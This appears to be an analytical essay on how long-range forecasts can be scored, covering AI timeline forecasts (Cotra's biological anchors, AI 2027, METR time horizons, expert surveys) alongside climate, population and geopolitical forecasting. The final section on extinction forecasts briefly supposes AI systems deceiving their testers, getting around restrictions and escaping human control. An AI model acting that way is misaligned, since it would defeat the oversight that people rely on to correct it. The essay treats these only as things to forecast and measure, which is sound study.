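Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy considered the method the best available, but acknowledged in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that it had little history, whereas many experts had worked on climate models for decades. Six years later, there is a record for the method's inputs but still almost no evidence about the relationship between computation and transformative AI.

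### Shorter forecasts that have come due

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming far more capable than people. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and updated the grades in July. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen about three years after.

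They calculate that the rapid takeoff in the scenario would then happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the range becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its outcome, so others can check their grading. The 65% figure can make errors look smaller than they are. If the predicted growth is tenfold in a year, 65% of that pace gives about 4.5-fold growth, less than half the expected level. The average also hides differences between measures. For example, progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was surprisingly slow compared with the prediction of 85% by mid-2025.

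Other forecasts have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and its superforecasters underestimated spending on training. *AI 2027* and the expert panels erred in opposite directions over similar years, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 32 milestones from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts with the years by which respondents gave each a 50% chance of happening. The median date was 2023 for translating as well as a fluent amateur and 2022 for handling telephone banking as well as a person. The article marks neither as achieved. It describes such judgments as hard and subjective, and a different grader might well have passed the translation systems of the time.

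The same respondents gave each milestone a probability of happening by 2026. By the end of this year, a scorer can check whether the milestones they considered 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. The 32 results will be closely related, since one advance in language models could settle many of them at once.

#### A forecast overtaken in weeks

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest software task that AI would, by the end of the year, be able to complete in about half of its attempts. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a little under 20 hours.

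*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. She now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If her January percentiles came from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they gave more than 100 hours only about a 1% chance. Her January range was far too narrow by her own later judgment, although the year isn't over.

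It may be impossible to score this forecast properly. The 95% interval for the February model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues at the testing organisation METR could create enough harder ones. Scoring a forecast requires a measure that still works when progress is faster than expected.

These short forecasts test whether forecasters understand current trends. They are much weaker evidence of how well those forecasters can predict the 2040s, partly because they all cover the same few years of rapid investment. A forecaster who did well in those years may have been optimistic at the right time.

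### Have AI dates moved predictably?

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, an early expert survey implied a median forecast of about 2060 for transformative AI. The AI Impacts median was still about 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the survey published in September 2026.

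The median was 2060 in the 2016 survey, and its three revisions since then were 0, −13 and −5 years. They average −6 years, with a standard error of nearly 4, so they are too few and too uneven to show that the next revision will also be downward. Repeating the 13-year revision of 2023 would have given a median of about 2034 in the next survey, eight years earlier than the actual result.

The respondents and some of the questions changed between surveys, and a slightly different question in the early survey produced much later dates. Some of each revision may therefore reflect who answered and what they were asked, rather than changes of opinion. A scorer could isolate changes of opinion by comparing only people who answered the same question in consecutive surveys.

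Unlike a projection for a fixed year, a median date can move even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If someone thinks there is a 5% chance of transformative AI each year, their median is always about thirteen and a half years away, so the date moves one year later every year that it doesn't arrive. By this reasoning, survey medians should have drifted somewhat later between 2016 and 2026. They moved 18 years earlier, so respondents were probably more surprised than the raw revisions suggest.

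A long-range AI forecast can be scored before it comes due by tracking the probability it gives for a fixed year. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022, while her median moved from 2050 to 2040. She acknowledged an incentive to revise too little, because a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. She also felt pressure in the other direction because most people around her expected transformative AI soon, and we can't tell from one revision which pressure was stronger.

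Other dates have moved in both directions. Some on the forecasting site Metaculus have become later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates slightly earlier again.

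The group plans to publish updates every quarter, so five years would provide about twenty revisions, enough for a modest test of whether the revisions are predictable. The group has also changed its model between updates, so a scorer will need to rerun the old model with the new data to find out how much of each revision came from the data.

### What to publish now for a scorer in 2050

Cotra's report is unusually easy to check because she released the model's code and spreadsheets with her best, conservative and aggressive inputs. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) also invited readers to try their own. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that publishing an estimate with so many caveats is a mistake. The concern is reasonable, since people remember the date without the caveats, but publishing the calculation made it possible to trace most of the error to one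 growth rate.

The report also has flaws as a record of a forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that the report was still a draft at more than 200 pages. It is spread across several online documents, and Cotra warned that Open Philanthropy might edit it substantially. It never gives Cotra's reduction for algorithmic progress as a separate figure, so Hadshar had to guess a factor of 1.7 to apply the reduction to the superforecasters' numbers.

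Publishing inputs and code is thus an established practice. The fuller list here is an inference from this case and from the older fields:

- **A fixed edition.** Put a dated copy in a public archive, and keep every later edition beside it, including abandoned ones.
- **The condition.** Say whether the forecast allows for war, regulation or a deliberate slowdown. Cotra's model left out outside events that might halt AI research, so a long government pause would make her date wrong without showing that the model was.
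- **Inputs as ranges.** Give each input a probability distribution and a reason, and list every judgmental adjustment as its own number. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for key growth rates.
- **Code and data.** Archive a model that runs without an outside service, a copy of the original data, and the result of changing each input by itself.
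- **Intermediate values.** Give figures for 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, and state what should have happened by each date if the computing requirement is right.
- **Outcome measures.** Name the organisation and data series that will settle each value, and a replacement in case the series ends or the test becomes too easy.
- **A benchmark.** Choose a simple rule in advance, such as growth at the average rate of the last five years, with another that lets growth slow.

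An entry written this way might forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will use 10²⁸ operations, with an 80% range of 3 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ (these numbers are invented). It would name Epoch AI's database as the source, company filings as the backup source, and the 2020–2025 growth rate as the benchmark. A scorer could check the forecast in 2031, nineteen years before the main forecast comes due, and if it had missed, rerun the rest of the model with the correct figure.

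## Limits of the comparison with AI

Suppose one forecaster gives general AI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and another gives it 50%. If it arrives, the outcome favours the second forecaster by 10 to 1 (50% ÷ 5%). If it doesn't, the outcome favours the first by only 1.9 to 1 (95% ÷ 50%), and someone who had trusted both equally would be only about 66% confident in the first after waiting more than twenty years.

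Temperature and population projections provide much more evidence for scoring than forecasts of a single event, because each year brings a new measurement to compare with the projection. Neighbouring years are closely related, though, so each measurement adds less information than it seems to. A forecast of an event can also be scored over time, though slowly, if the forecaster gives a probability for each year. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. Ten years without the event favour the first forecaster by 2.3 to 1, twenty years by 5.5 to 1, and 27 years by about 10 to 1.

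### How much inertia AI has

Population and climate both change slowly, because most people alive today will still be alive in three decades and the ocean takes decades to respond to past forcing. AI companies, by contrast, can replace their leading models within months.

The computing behind those models changes less quickly. Chips last for several years, data centres and power stations take years to build, and companies commit much of their spending in advance. Forecasters can therefore base estimates of computing power on what is already built or committed, but only for a short time ahead. If the stock of chips grew 3.6-fold a year, like the computing power of the largest training runs, today's chips would supply about 2% of the total after three years. Solar panels last for decades, but capacity grew so fast after 2010 that knowing how many panels already existed hardly helped to predict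 later capacity.

Progress can also speed up without faster growth in computing. The testing organisation METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

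In the simplified version of Cotra's biological anchors model, the timeline depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, reaching transformative AI takes a little under twelve years. It would take eight years if algorithms improved at twice that pace (9-fold a year), and fifteen at half the pace. Even a forecaster who predicted computing power perfectly would not know which of these to expect. METR had access to Anthropic's data but looked only 12 months ahead for obstacles to further progress. It saw no major ones, but was not confident in that conclusion.

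### Measures that change

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve has to fall to 50% at a longer task length to fit its results. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

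Other reasonable choices would have changed the result more. These are METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Calculation | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| After the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |

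The second row gives the model better results than it achieved, yet its time horizon is shorter. This is because failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it falls more steeply. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these calculations, often a factor of two in either direction. The tasks' lengths are also uncertain, because as of January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

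Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a constant doubling time assumes that the two increases are equally hard.

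Mathematics tests have needed larger corrections. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, written by mathematicians, that Epoch AI uses to compare models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A revision the next month corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). A forecast that a model would score 90% on the old version was therefore partly a forecast of how it would do on faulty problems.

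Demographers have also coped with large revisions, as they did after Nigeria's 1991 census. Scorers can keep the old data, recalculate the error with the new data and publish both error figures. They can do the same with AI measures if testers release enough detail, as METR did for its March correction. AI companies may not release that much. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report on its acceleration most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

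### Disagreements that better data can't settle

Some changes to AI measures change the quantity being measured, whereas a better census estimates the same population more accurately. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, describe these abilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) as getting harder to measure.

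People also disagree about what the time horizon measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original measure's main authors said that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, though many people read it that way. Both could be right, because success on tasks that a computer can mark is a different quantity from success in ordinary research. Forecasters need to say which of the two they are forecasting.

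General AI is even harder to score, because people dispute what the term means and a grader still has to answer yes or no. Suppose a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and by then one system can do every office job but can't learn an unfamiliar trade as quickly as a person. The forecast's squared error is 0.04 if the grader counts this system as general AI and 0.64 if not. Two graders may agree completely about what the system can do and still disagree about whether it counts, so more testing won't settle the question. By contrast, a 1% revision to a population count moves a projection's error by only about one percentage point.

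Forecasters can avoid much of this by naming a test and a judge in advance, or by giving a separate probability for each of several definitions. But a precise test may miss what people care about. A model could pass every test in the definition while the economy hardly changed, and the forecast would be correct but of little use to anyone planning for a transformed economy.

### Muehlhauser's search for a record

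Vague wording has made some earlier AI forecasts hard to score. One forecast, made in 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asks whether that would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess.

Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder that later published Cotra's report, and wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of these forecasts, found a few, which had serious flaws, and commissioned another. His main conclusion was that he could learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

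Some of the old forecasts were easy to check. A 1972 forecast for carbon dioxide in 2000 was 380 ppm, and the actual level was 370 ppm. Others were precise but hard to score. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources for the outcome disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could tell whether someone who was right half the time had been overconfident. There was usually no simple benchmark to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser also found no sign that forecasters in even the most prominent studies had gone back to check their forecasts, which suggests that they had little incentive to be accurate.

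This lack of evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. But it does make climate, population and energy exceptions, and subjects with such orderly records may also be easier to predict, so their record could make long-range forecasting look better than it generally is. AI forecasters can fix most of the faults Muehlhauser lists by publishing numbers, probabilities and benchmarks. Careful wording can't resolve his uncertainty about how closely past forecasts resembled the ones his organisation needed to make.

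### Forecasts of world politics 25 years ahead

Four years later, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a small study, provided some of the missing evidence. It scored probabilities that 13 forecasters gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation.

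The table shows the average squared errors at 25 years, where lower is better. The last benchmark is a constant forecast equal to the rate at which events happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the event happened | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Benchmark: no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
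| Benchmark: actual rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The specialists' error on nuclear weapons was half that of the harder benchmark. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialist knowledge made no difference on borders.

The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, but weak evidence of how many political events can be forecast that far ahead. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects, and the period was fairly calm. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and all the successes on nuclear weapons come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which appeared in both rounds.

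The researchers had many questions, so they could test how much a disputed outcome mattered. Counting the border between China and India as changed raised the 25-year error on borders only from 0.15 to 0.17. If a forecaster has only one question about general AI, a dispute over its outcome could change the entire score.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the team's reply to its commentators, discusses political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a nuclear weapon, and a specialist can check for both, whereas borders change for reasons that differ from place to place. By that standard, forecasts of computing power look more promising than forecasts of general AI, since a training run needs chips, electricity and money, while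 researchers still disagree about what general AI requires. General AI also has no past rate of occurrence for forecasters to start from, whereas each kind of change in the study had occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

#### Nuclear war

In 1997 the same researchers also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The averages were:

| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
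|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the result, with an average squared error of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been 28%.

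The 50- and 100-year forecasts are the most useful for the comparison with AI. The specialists had the better record at 10 and 25 years, but their longer forecasts were almost the same as everyone else's, so relying on the specialists did not narrow the range of long-term forecasts. Similarly, someone who forecasts AI benchmarks well until 2030 may be no better than others at forecasting 2060.

### Forecasts of human extinction

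Some forecasters give a probability that AI will kill everyone. These forecasts can be scored only if that doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody will be left to score them.

This makes the scores misleading as well as incomplete. Imagine 100 worlds that each face a true extinction risk of 10%. One forecaster says 0% and another correctly says 10%:

| | Forecast of 0% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
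| Average squared error in the 90 surviving worlds | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average squared error in all 100 worlds | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The forecaster who said 10% is better overall but looks worse to every surviving scorer. Survival is only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 0% as if it is 10%, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat even that difference as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. If the warning led companies or governments to act, survival would be even weaker evidence about the original risk.

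Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare disasters, because it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. If the event happened, someone who gave it 1% would receive a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for someone who gave it 10%. This is a sensible way to score forecasts of a nuclear war that leaves survivors, but it can't be used for extinction because nobody would be left to do the scoring.

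Parts of an extinction forecast can still be scored. Suppose a forecaster reaches 10% in three steps:

- There is a 50% chance that companies build AI far more capable than people by 2050.
- If they do, there is a 40% chance that they lose control of it.
- If they lose control, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies.

In 2050, researchers can score the forecast probability of building such systems. They can score the forecaster's figures for computing power and AI abilities much sooner. They can also check forecasts of how often AI systems deceive their testers or get around restrictions, and of whether attempts to fix this work. Forecasts about losing control of AI are harder to score fairly, because the record will include only the losses of control that people survived.

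None of this tests the last step. Another forecaster might agree about everything else but put the chance that everyone dies after a loss of control at 1%, which makes the overall risk 0.2%. The two will get the same scores no matter how many intermediate questions they answer. The 1996 sea-level projection had a milder version of this problem with Antarctic ice loss, milder because later measurements can expose a mistake.

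Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by measuring how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, and working out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. This is the best argument for taking a detailed extinction forecast seriously, but the method requires testing the parts and knowing how they fit together. Smaller AI accidents could provide some of that knowledge, for example by showing how quickly people regain control and how much damage occurs first. A forecaster who used those accidents to estimate the risk of extinction would still have to assume how much worse a far more capable system could be, and the forecaster's earlier scores would not show whether that assumption was right.
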